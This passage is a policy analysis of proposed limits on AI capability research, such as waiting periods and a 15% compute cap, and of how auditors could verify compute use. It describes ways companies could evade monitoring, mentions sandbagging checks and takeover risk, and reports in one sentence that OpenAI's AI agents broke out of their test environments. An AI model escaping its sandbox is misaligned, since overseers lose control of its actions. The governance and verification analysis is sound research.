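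A year later, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) still called the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They think the main question is whether experiments need to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. If so, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms alone would not remove this bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier runs by the same proportion.

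There may be other ways round a cap. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. They could also favour methods that need less compute, or find improvements without running experiments. Each of these would weaken a cap, though a company would need researchers, probably automated ones, to find them.

Chan and colleagues also discuss r, the returns to research effort. When r is above 1 and AI does all the research, each improvement adds enough research capacity to bring the next one sooner. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from past progress in three areas of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the ranges around these estimates are wide, and two of the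 three include values below 1.

These estimates also come from a period when companies were adding chips very quickly. Some gains that look like better software may have depended on more compute. If so, r would be lower when the supply of compute is fixed or growing slowly, which suggests that historical estimates understate how much delay a strict cap would cause.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) makes a rough estimate that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival with equally capable AI might do research about 1.9 times as fast. That implies an exponent on compute of about 0.51 (ln 1.9 / ln 3.5), so cutting compute to 0.23 of its former level would leave research at 0.47 of its former speed. This is almost the same result as in the simple example, but for a different reason. Parrack counts both the additional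 experiments and the additional AI researchers, and gets a modest gain because research does not divide neatly among many workers.

A cap of 15% would therefore probably slow a company's research to between a quarter and a half of its previous speed, at least at first. While most researchers are human, the speed could be slightly above half if labor easily substitutes for compute.

### How the AI Futures Model works

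To turn research speed into dates, a forecaster also needs to know how quickly AI takes over the research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) builds on older forecasts that measured progress in effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE had added a feedback loop in which AI automates a growing share of research tasks.

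In the AI Futures Model, the loop works roughly as follows:

1. A company's effective compute determines how capable its AI is.
2. More capable AI automates more of the coding and has better research taste, which is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them.
3. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each.
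4. The resulting research effort makes the software more efficient, though each further gain is harder to find than the last.
5. More efficient software raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

In this model, factors outside the loop determine how fast the company's chip supply grows. Once AI can write code very quickly, experiment compute becomes the main constraint. A cap therefore has a large effect, which partly reflects the model's assumptions about how research works.

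The modellers estimate a delay by running the model with and without a limit and comparing the dates at which AI reaches a milestone. They repeat this with many values for the uncertain quantities and report the median delay.

### The estimated delays

The published estimates measure delay to different milestones. Superhuman AI Researcher is the point at which AI could fully automate AI research, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the later point at which it could do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, a later milestone than either. The other figures in the table are from Lifland and, for the cap, from Larsen and Dean.

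| Limit | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Other milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | | | 2–3 days (dangerous capabilities) |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days (superintelligence) |
| 60-day waiting period | | | 126 days (superintelligence) |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | |
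| 15% research cap from January 2027 | | | About a year (intelligence explosion) |

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. Postponing it by six weeks, as Anthropic has done with its next model, produces an overall delay of only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime and the run can use what the researchers learn. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the delay, but even double the figure would be less than a week.

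A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. It still leaves the company with its previous model, which, as Gould and Bostock note, is only slightly behind. If research speed depends only on how capable the available AI is, a short wait produces a delay of roughly

wait × ln(speed-up)

where the speed-up is the factor by which research accelerates between the start of the rule and the milestone. A speed-up of 2.7 gives a delay equal to the wait, and a speed-up of 7.4 gives one twice as long. These two values would reproduce Lifland's figures for a 14-day wait. With a speed-up of 7.4, a year's delay would take a wait of six months, and probably somewhat more, since the formula overstates the effect of long waits.

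The estimate for the cap is the roughest, as Larsen and Dean acknowledge, but it is at least consistent with the simple production function. If AI would otherwise reach some milestone in a year and the cap cuts research speed to 0.48 times its uncapped level, reaching the milestone takes about 25 months, a delay of 13 months. This calculation ignores growth in the number of chips, which would shorten the delay, and the effect of the cap on automated labour, which would lengthen it.

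### How far to trust these numbers

The 60- to 90-day estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If the rule covered only major new models, a company could keep using slightly better ones in its research without waiting. The estimates also assume compliance. Lifland stresses that the figures are medians of wide distributions.

The forecasts behind the model changed sharply in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led the project to conclude that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They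 now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They looked for the reason the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

Outsiders also can't easily check the evidence that prompted the change. METR had extensive access to Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organizations were quite unsure how to combine it.

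The choice of model can also shift the starting forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) simplified the AI Futures Model and used deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. This model predates the November evidence and does not estimate the effect of a cap.

The delays would change if the starting forecast were later. A cap that halves research speed would generally add more time if the research would otherwise take five years than if it would take one, although growth in the number of chips would offset part of the difference. A waiting period would gain less time if research accelerated less. Gould and Bostock's figures don't independently check these estimates because they come from the same model.

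The ranking of the limits is more reliable than the estimated delay from each. In almost any model of research where experiments continue, postponing one run would gain less time than a two-week wait on every AI model. The advantage of a strict cap over a 60 to 90-day wait is less certain, because it depends on how important compute is to progress and how strongly AI speeds up its own development.

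### What separates a timid limit from a meaningful one

The most important difference is whether a limit slows the search for better algorithms or only delays the use of those the company has already found. Delaying a training run postpones a model while experiments continue. A research cap reduces both the experiments and the automated researchers that design them. A waiting period falls in between, because it keeps the company from using its newest automated researchers but does not limit the number of experiments.

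A limit also has to cut compute by a large amount relative to how fast compute is growing. You found that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If research compute grows at similar rates, growth offsets a small cut within weeks. The table shows this for a company that starts with 66% of its compute in capability research. The second column gives its research speed if labour stays constant, σ = 1, and compute and labour have equal exponents.

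| Research share under the cap | Research speed | Compute growth cancelled if the fleet grows 4× a year | If it grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.95 | 25 days | 32 days |
| 50% | 0.87 | 2.4 months | 3 months |
| 33% | 0.71 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 15% | 0.48 | 13 months | 16 months |
| 5% | 0.28 | 22 months | 28 months |

A company that moved a tenth of its research compute to other work would cancel only about a month of growth in that compute. To cancel a year's growth, it would have to give up roughly two thirds to three quarters of its research compute. The cancelled growth shows whether a cut is big enough to notice, but it doesn't measure the delay to AI capabilities, because the company keeps its algorithms and staff.

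The delay also depends on coverage. Lifland warns that a company can evade almost any limit on research inputs by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Suppose the example company reports using 15% of its chips for research, as the cap allows, but uses another 10% without declaring it. Its real research share is then 25%, and if its fleet grows fourfold a year, the cap cancels about 8 months of growth instead of 13. A rule that exempts some frontier companies has a similar weakness, because dangerous AI arrives when the first company builds it.

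How useful a limit is also depends on how long it lasts and when it applies. A company working at 0.48 of its normal speed for six months loses about three months of progress. To lose a full year, it would have to work at that speed for nearly two years, and it might recover some of the lost time after the cap ends. felipecalerof argues that a pause that ends before the critical period might even shorten that period. A percentage cap has a milder version of the same problem, since the AI Futures Project expects most of the delay from such a cap to come while AI is still relatively weak.

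By these standards, the six-week pretraining delay is weak, however costly it may be for the company. The 14-day wait is also small, though Lifland values it as practice. A wait of 60 to 90 days that covered every improvement would slow progress, but only to a limited extent. The 15% cap is the only limit in the table of delays that would greatly reduce research, and it would still need good coverage and probably a couple of years in force.

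### Whether a year is enough

Larsen and Dean think a year of delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover or to solve the other problems that recursive self-improvement would create. They would use the year to put a more durable policy in place. Lifland does not think anyone is a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to make a superintelligent AI safe, even if AI speeds up safety research. Lifland would pause capability research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years.

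Amodei, whose company would be subject to the limits, is more optimistic about short delays. In September he argued that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks the danger depends heavily on how carefully companies build AI and how well societies govern it. If he is right, a company mainly needs enough time to test its models, secure them against theft and fix the faults it finds. A much longer delay would then postpone AI's benefits and add little safety.

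Parrack adds that a moderate slowdown might delay AI development less than it seems to. OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, some of it after its AI agents broke out of their test environments. A steadier pace that avoided such setbacks could be nearly as fast. This is a good argument that a modest limit would cause little delay, but it doesn't show that a modest limit would be enough.

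Gan's economic model also gives some support to shorter delays, because most of the reduction in risk comes from extra safety research rather than from capabilities arriving later. In the model, slower progress also leaves society exposed for longer to the risks at each level of capability, a drawback that advocates of a cap seldom mention. Whether delay helps on balance depends on how quickly people learn to make AI safer in the time they gain.

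The main objection to Amodei's position is that he assumes the safety problem is mostly a matter of care and execution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but doubts that the same approach will work for superintelligence. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no direct evidence either way.

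Even if a year or two of delay would be enough, the 60 to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes would probably not provide it. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would produce a delay of about four months. An agency could extend the wait, as Amodei suggests, but would have to do so several times to gain a year. Of the limits with published estimates, only the 15% cap is estimated to provide at least a year, the lower end of Amodei's range.

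## Counting compute and deciding what is research

To enforce a cap of 15%, a regulator has to know how much compute a company used and for what. The AI industry has no agreed way to work this out. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), the question of which activities to count is unresolved. The paper mentions only one earlier set of public guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large technology companies.

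The most detailed method designed for a cap is the verified compute allocation disclosure. A company regularly reports how it used its compute, and an independent auditor checks the report. In the version that Larsen and Dean published in November 2026, the company:

1. logs every workload on its chips;
2. converts the chip-hours to a single unit;
3. classifies each workload as capability research or something else;
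4. estimates how much compute sat idle;
5. publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.

Lifland considers the checked records essential and publication only desirable, since a regulator could enforce a cap using private records. Publication matters more while no law exists, because it lets rivals check whether a company that says it is slowing down is doing so. Anthropic has proposed compute allocation as a public measure of the pace of AI development, and expects its own allocation to change if companies coordinate on that pace.

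### Logging the workloads

The log covers all the compute a company uses, which may differ greatly from what it owns. Epoch AI makes the same distinction in its estimates because some developers rent most of their chips from cloud companies. Those developers would have very little to report if the log covered only chips they owned.

Every entry lists the chip type, time window and chip-hours. The rest of the entry depends on the kind of workload. Text is measured in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

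| Workload | Who ran it | Other details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; the AI agent that started the job; any jobs or agents it started in turn |
| External inference | The customer's account or access key | Model; tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | An internal access key | Model; tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training; any research jobs it launched |
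| Monitoring | The monitor's owner | Model; tokens; transcript; the workload it monitors |

Links between log entries help show what each workload was for. If a coding agent launches a training run, for example, the log connects the two, so anyone classifying the agent's work can see what it led to. In Larsen and Dean's sample log, a misuse classifier reads 41 million tokens, the same number as in one of the customer entries. An auditor could follow the link from the classifier to the traffic it screens and check that the token counts match.

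### Converting chip-hours

One training job in the sample log used 96,000 hours on GB200 chips. Epoch AI counts one GB200 as 2.53 H100s, so the job used about 243,000 H100-equivalent hours. The company would convert every other entry in the same way and add up the results.

The ratios are less exact than they look. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that chips of different designs do different amounts of work per operation, so comparing their rated speeds can mislead. Memory speeds are also hard to compare, because analysts usually measure how fast data reaches a processor from separate memory chips, while Groq and Cerebras build the memory into the processor itself. A chip might therefore be worth two H100s for one task and three for another.

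Under a percentage cap, some of these errors cancel out. If a company uses the same mix of chips for research and for customers, a wrong ratio changes both totals by the same proportion and leaves the research share unchanged. But a company could exploit the errors by choosing which chips to use for research. Suppose the official ratio counts a chip as 0.66 of an H100, but the chip does the work of 0.8 of an H100 in the company's experiments. By running all its research on these chips and serving customers on others, the company could do 21% more research than it reported. Under an absolute cap, an error in the ratio changes the real allowance even if the company doesn't try to exploit it. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their conversion ratios in each disclosure, which would at least make it easy to spot a change that favours the company.

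Chip-hours also don't measure how efficiently a company uses its chips. If a company went from running its chips at 30% of their peak speed to 40%, it would get a third more operations from each chip-hour, with no change in its reported compute.

### Classifying the workloads

Larsen and Dean propose that a mix of AI systems and people classify the workloads. They count a workload as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They admit that capability research is hard to define precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with compute that it reports as something else.

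Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capability research such that restricting the activities it covers would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabel or rearrange their work to avoid it. The definition should also be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on most cases. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet these requirements, but they prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies some compute for safety research, and because serving customers spreads both the power of AI and knowledge of what it can do. If the boundaries caused too many disputes, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

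They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let useful capability research go uncounted. They also regard activities that use very little compute as negligible. The evidence on this is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute needed to develop 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources, compute requirements doubled every year, which suggests that small workloads are becoming less important. But Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would be enough, and some good ideas may need few chips. A regulator could reasonably ignore one small job, but ignoring all of them would be riskier because a company could split its research into thousands of jobs, each below the threshold.

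Idle compute includes spare chips kept ready to replace broken ones, chips that are down for repair, and new racks that have not started work. If a percentage cap is based on total compute, idle chips increase the amount a company may use for research. Suppose a company with 1 million H100-equivalents may use 20% of them for capability research. If it bought old chips equal to another 100,000 H100-equivalents and left them switched off, its allowance would rise from 200,000 to 220,000. A government could prevent this by setting the cap as a share of working compute only.

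### The example company before and after

The table shows Larsen and Dean's full example. The hours are calculated by assuming that the company has 1 million H100-equivalents, which gives it 336 million H100-equivalent hours in a two-week period.

| Use of compute | Share before | Share after | Hours before (millions) | Hours after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 64 | 171 |
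| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% | 7 | 3 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% | 13 | 37 |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% | 215 | 64 |
| Other research | 4% | 11% | 13 | 37 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 24 | 24 |

The example's figures add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate from the 19% for customers. One caption describes it as part of that 19%, which would make the sum 98%. All of the 2% counts as capability work, which brings the capability total to 66%. After reallocation, that total is 20%, with 19% for research and 1% for customer use that feeds into training.

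The company has moved 46% of its compute. Serving customers takes 32 percentage points of this, and safeguard classifiers and other research take 7 each. The classifiers need more compute because they screen customers' requests, and in both versions the company uses about a fifth as much compute on them as on serving customers. Capability research keeps 30% of its former compute.

The starting point is plausible for a company like Anthropic, where Downing reports that less than a third of the compute bill went to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and customers in 2025, so the same cap would require a smaller cut there. If all of OpenAI's research compute counted as capability research, the company would keep 40% of it under a 20% cap. A uniform percentage cap therefore requires the largest cuts from companies that devote the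 largest share of their compute to research.

### What the company publishes

Each disclosure would include the allocation, an explanation of how the company and the auditor estimated it, any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classified as something other than capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

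The random sample lets outsiders judge where the company is drawing the line. If a fraction f of the compute in this category really belongs to capability research, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears in a sample of 30 is roughly

1 − (1 − f)^30

If a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, a single disclosure has a 96% chance of including some of it. If only a hundredth is mislabelled, that chance falls to 26%, though the cumulative chance grows as new samples appear every two weeks. A reader still has to recognise the problem from a short description, which a company can word to sound harmless.

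The cap can cover a longer period than the two weeks between reports. A company may run small experiments for months and then start a very large training run. A cap on each two-week period would prevent such a run even if the company stayed well below its limit over the year. A yearly cap would allow it, but would also let a company concentrate its research in a few months.

### Borderline workloads

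**Synthetic data.** Generating training data counts as capability research under Larsen and Dean's definition, but a company may use the data long after generating it. A company that expects a cap could therefore stockpile data beforehand and save its later allowance for training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting all the compute that a project has used, which would include the earlier data generation. To apply this to a cap, which limits compute per period rather than per project, a regulator could count the compute used to generate old data against a company's allowance when the company trains on that data.

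**Customer conversations.** Compute used to serve customers normally falls outside the cap, but if the company then trains on a conversation, or on a paraphrase of it, Larsen and Dean count the compute that produced it as capability work. After reallocation, the example company uses 52% of its compute to serve customers, including the 1% that feeds into training. If it trained on a tenth of this traffic, its capability total would rise from 20% to about 24%. The company might also decide to train on a conversation months after reporting it as customer service, and would then have to correct its old disclosures. The AI Futures Project favours a ban on training on customer data, which would be simpler, but companies would lose a useful source of information about what customers need.

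**Reinforcement learning rollouts** are a model's attempts at practice tasks. Generating them looks like ordinary inference because the chips are only running the model, but the company scores the attempts and uses them to train it. Larsen and Dean record rollouts as internal inference and count them as capability research when they serve that purpose. An auditor who classified workloads by what the chips were doing, not by how the results were used, would miss them. The same problem arises if an outside firm generates the attempts and sells them to the company. The AI Futures Project's ban on buying AI-generated data would prevent this.

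**Internal coding agents.** An agent is doing capability research when it speeds up the company's training code but not when it repairs the billing system, and often the same agent will do both in one afternoon. The log shows any research jobs the agent launches, but not its help in explaining a result or editing code that a person later runs. Auditors can check for that help if they have transcripts. If the purpose of a session is still unclear, Westover and Sheffield's preference for overcounting suggests counting all of it, which would give the company a reason to keep its research agents separate from its other agents.

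**Evaluations.** Companies test models both to find dangers and to learn which training methods work best. A test of whether a model would help someone make a weapon is safety work, but a coding test that researchers use to choose between two algorithms is part of capability research. A job's name may not show which kind it is. One job in the sample log runs an evaluation script on a set of reinforcement learning tasks for 12,400 chip-hours, and could be either. Auditors would need to know who received the results and how they used them. If the same results serve both purposes, the broad definition counts the evaluation as capability research, so some safety testing draws on the same allowance as training.

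**Customers whose data the company does not retain.** Some customers require an AI company not to keep their prompts or the model's answers. The company can still log the access key, model, chip type, time and number of tokens, but neither these logs nor its monitoring of the traffic preserves a transcript. A company could therefore disguise its own research as confidential customer use. If a third of customer compute were confidential, there would be no transcripts for about 17% of the example company's compute after reallocation, nearly as much as its whole capability total. Auditors could check who controls the accounts and whether the pattern of use makes sense. Reading the conversations would be more reliable, but it would break the promise that made customers willing to send their data.

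**Purchased AI services.** A company can also pay to use another company's model to write research code or generate data. The work runs on the seller's chips and the seller reports it as serving a customer, so neither company reports it as capability research. Two frontier companies could buy research help from each other, and both would appear to be devoting more compute to customers. Larsen and Dean worry about outside compute partly because this can happen without anyone intending to deceive the auditor. They want each company to state that it is not doing this. A regulator that preferred to count purchases could estimate the compute from invoices, though prices also include the seller's profit.

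### Safety research that also improves capabilities

Much safety research also makes models more useful. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces the chance of harmful behaviour and improves the product. Under Larsen and Dean's broad definition, this work counts towards the cap. The rule is hard to exploit, but a company that wanted to do more of this work would have to do less ordinary capability research. It might prefer safety projects with no commercial use, even if other projects would do more for safety.

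The overlap also affects how early a government can fix the share of compute for safety. In Gan's economic model, a government loses little by committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities.

There are two main ways to give mixed research its own allocation without creating a large loophole. The first is for an auditor to judge each project. In the AI Futures Project's version, auditors would check that the company was using the compute for safety research and estimate how much it would gain by building any capability insights into its frontier models. If the gains were large, the government could adjust the required amount of safety compute.

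An auditor can allow experiments on a company's best models and production code without making them public. But the auditor needs to understand frontier research well enough to predict what a result is worth, and the company knows far more about this. Companies would also have a strong interest in what the auditor decides. Two competent auditors could disagree about the same project.

The second answer, which the AI Futures Project prefers and credits to Evan Hubinger, is to require companies to publish their research. Competitors would then share any capability gain, so auditors would not have to judge what each project was worth. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

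Publication weakens the incentive to do capability research but does not remove it. A company gets a head start between making a discovery and publishing it, and one with more chips may gain more from a shared algorithm than its competitors do. Publication also spreads any capability gains to every company, including those in China. The AI Futures Project would accept publication of all AI research under an international agreement, but would require it only for safety research if the United States acted alone. It adds that the difference between the two cases depends on whether Chinese companies would have stolen the algorithms anyway.

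The rule would also hinder safety research, because companies would keep their best production code out of experiments they had to publish. The project's exceptions, for code approved in advance and for individual cases that auditors accept, would reduce this problem. Companies would still publish the results of workloads in the safety allocation by default. The auditors would have full access to the original records and would be instructed to make sure that any capability progress became public.

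These exceptions bring back some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid, because an auditor has to recognise capability progress before insisting on its release. But the auditor would judge only the material a company wanted to withhold. Publication therefore seems the better default for work that can be made public without much harm, while an auditor's judgement seems better for experiments that depend on a company's most valuable code.

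The AI Futures Project would begin with a safety minimum of about 5%. Larsen and Dean's example company devotes 4% to other research before any reallocation, so the first step would demand little extra research, and the main change would be publication. The government would then adjust the rules for publication and redaction until the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum to perhaps 25%.

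The phase-in would also change how much compute was left for ordinary capability research. If companies had to use at least 70% of their compute for customers throughout, a 5% safety minimum would leave up to 25% for capability research, and raising the safety minimum to 25% would reduce this to 5%. A government that wanted to hold capability research to 5% from the beginning would have to start with a customer minimum of about 90% and lower it as the safety minimum rose.

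## Independent audits inside AI companies

A cap on research compute gives every company a reason to undercount what it uses. A company that leaves chips out of its total, or records experiments as work for customers, can build better models while its competitors keep to the cap. Larsen and Dean worry about executives who lie and about staff who hide a project from their own leadership. They also expect some people to favour readings of the rules that lower the reported total, without meaning to deceive anyone. A reporting duty would probably help even before an audit, because a chief executive who signs the report will want to be sure it is true.

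According to Lifland, an outside auditor must establish that the company used the compute the auditor can see in the way it claimed, and that it is not using any other compute. An audit can establish one without the other. A perfectly labelled log is of little use if it omits a tenth of the chips, and a complete list of chips does not show what they were used for.

The table shows how three kinds of error would affect a company with 1 million H100-equivalents that reports using 15% of them for capability research. In each case, another 50,000 H100-equivalents of research go uncounted.

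| Error | True research share | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips missing from the log | 19% | Compare the log with chip purchases, cloud contracts and power use |
| Research on outside compute, such as purchased AI services | 19% | Examine invoices and ask suppliers for their records |
| Research logged as something else | 20% | Trace a random sample of workloads to the people who used the results |

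Wrong labels do slightly more damage than missing chips of the same number, because they increase research without increasing the company's total compute.

### Finding all the compute

The auditor can start with records the company keeps for other reasons. Each purchase, lease or cloud contract for chips leaves invoices and delivery records. The auditor adds up the chips in these records and subtracts those sold, returned or scrapped to get an inventory for each day. Multiplying each day's inventory by 24 hours and summing over the reporting period gives the total chip-hours that the log must account for, including idle time.

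For the company in the table, that total is 336 million H100-equivalent hours every two weeks. If the log entries add up to only 310 million, 26 million hours are unaccounted for, nearly 8% of the total. There may be an innocent explanation, such as chips in a new building that haven't yet been connected to the logging system. The auditor should still count the missing hours as research until the company accounts for them, so that the company doesn't gain from keeping poor records.

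Large amounts of compute are also hard to keep out of a company's accounts. In the first half of 2026, even 1% of Anthropic's compute cost about $89 million. An auditor can compare the bills with the chip inventory and ask the suppliers to confirm both. The comparison should include subsidiaries and partners, since the company may use chips that another firm pays for.

Power use gives a rougher check that does not depend on the company's bookkeeping. A hall of chips listed as idle should draw much less electricity than one at work. Cooling and the mix of workloads also affect power use, so a whole-building meter will probably reveal an undeclared hall more easily than an error of 1 or 2%. For rented chips, the auditor would need the owner's meter readings.

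Finer measurements can also help show what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current flowing into a GPU as it trained models, ran them or sat idle. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, which in this experiment was inference and idling. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When hidden training alternated with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

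This would be most useful in a data centre that a company says it uses only to serve customers. Even there, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a million chips with a monitor each would produce over 100,000 false alarms an hour. The monitors would therefore have to combine evidence over longer periods or many chips. The method also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work, which the auditor should supervise. It separates training from inference, but a cap has to separate inference for customers from inference for the company's own research, and a current sensor probably can't distinguish a customer's coding agent from a researcher's.

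Auditors have to search for outside compute differently, because the chips never appear in the company's inventory. They can look through payments to cloud companies, data vendors and other AI developers, and ask researchers where their training data came from. Suppliers' records are a second source. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, studied developers who split or alter their workloads to avoid regulation. They concluded that cloud providers could probably detect this, given realistic assumptions about what the providers can observe. A regulator would still need the providers to look for it and report what they find.

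### Checking what the compute was for

Once the total is right, the auditor has to test the labels. A company runs too many jobs for people to read them all, so the auditor draws a random sample, weighted by compute. For each sampled job, the auditor reads the code or transcript, asks who received the results, and decides whether the label was correct. This requires much deeper access than the short project descriptions the company would publish could provide.

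If the auditor examines 300 workloads and finds none mislabelled, it can be 95% confident that the compute-weighted rate of mislabelling is below 1%. Estimating a rate of about 6% to within one percentage point would take a larger sample, of around 2,200 workloads. If each workload took an hour to review and a new report were due every two weeks, the audit would need 27 or 28 full-time reviewers at every company. The auditor could use a smaller sample in each period by combining results over several months, but a company could then exceed its cap for longer before anyone noticed.

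AI systems could do much of the reading. The AI Futures Project suggests having automated auditors review all of a company's AI research to see whether it has trained its models to underperform on tests. The same approach would suit compute labels. An AI reviewer could read every transcript inside the company's own systems and pass only the labels and the doubtful cases to a human auditor, so fewer secrets would leave the company. Some customers forbid the company to retain their conversations. If they agreed, the reviewer might be able to classify each conversation as it happened and keep only the label.

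The auditor would need to measure how often the AI reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose 20% of a company's compute goes to capability research, and the reviewer mislabels 5% of the research and 5% of everything else. It will report a research share of 23%, because there is four times as much non-research compute to mislabel. People can estimate both error rates by checking a sample by hand, and then correct the total. The correction works less well if the errors are deliberate or change over time, so the auditor should choose the reviewing model and, where possible, avoid one built by the company under audit.

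Software attestation could replace some of this trust with mathematical proof. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype with which a provider commits to a particular model in advance and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. They seem best suited to a waiting period, where the auditor needs to know which model was used. For a cap, the auditor also needs to know who requested each response and how they used it, which the proof does not establish.

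Attestation also adds a large overhead. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts it at 70 to 95 times. If that means extra compute, proving every response is infeasible, but proving one in a thousand would add only 7 to 10% to the compute used for inference. The auditor would have to wait until the company had produced the responses before choosing which ones to test.

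The blogger David (in Somerville) judged in December that technical tools for checking workloads were not ready to deploy (*Recent work on AI workload verification*, 2026). David was mainly discussing treaties, where inspectors may have to deal with an uncooperative government. An auditor inside an American company can rely more on ordinary evidence, such as bills, code and conversations with staff.

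### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff can explain what the records leave unclear. An engineer may know that a project labelled as safety work ended up improving the next model, or that a team has access to a cluster missing from the inventory. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify compute allocations if the penalties for cheating were harsh. It would still prefer auditors who work like privileged employees and can check for themselves that, for example, "customers" are really customers.

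The case for relying on whistleblowers is that a large secret project involves many people, any of whom might report it. If 50 people know about the project and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If each has only a 1% chance, this falls to 39%. As AI takes over more research, a hidden project might need only five people who understand its purpose. Even if each had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be only 23%. Interviews would then be less reliable in the situation that most worries advocates of a cap, and auditors would have to depend more on records of what AI agents did.

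Staff also need to know what they may tell an auditor, which is one issue in a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

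The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of OpenAI, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, all three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It is unclear from the two accounts who is right. A company can have good reasons to control how its secrets are shared, but it can also use confidentiality rules to punish inconvenient people. Either way, an employee who has followed the dispute may hesitate to answer an auditor's questions. A law could reduce the uncertainty by listing the records that staff may give an auditor, providing a secure way to hand them over, and forbidding companies to punish anyone who uses it. The auditor would also have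 a duty of confidentiality, so the company's secrets would still have some protection.

### How much error would remain

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic procedure of logging, classification, disclosure and outside checking is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that publishes its compute allocation voluntarily has only a modest reason to distort it, but the pressure to find loopholes becomes much stronger once the figure determines how much research the company may do. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then.

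They do not say in their summary of this estimate what the 6% is a share of. If they mean percentage points of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If they mean 6% of the reported research compute, the true figure would be at most about 16%, and the error would hardly matter.

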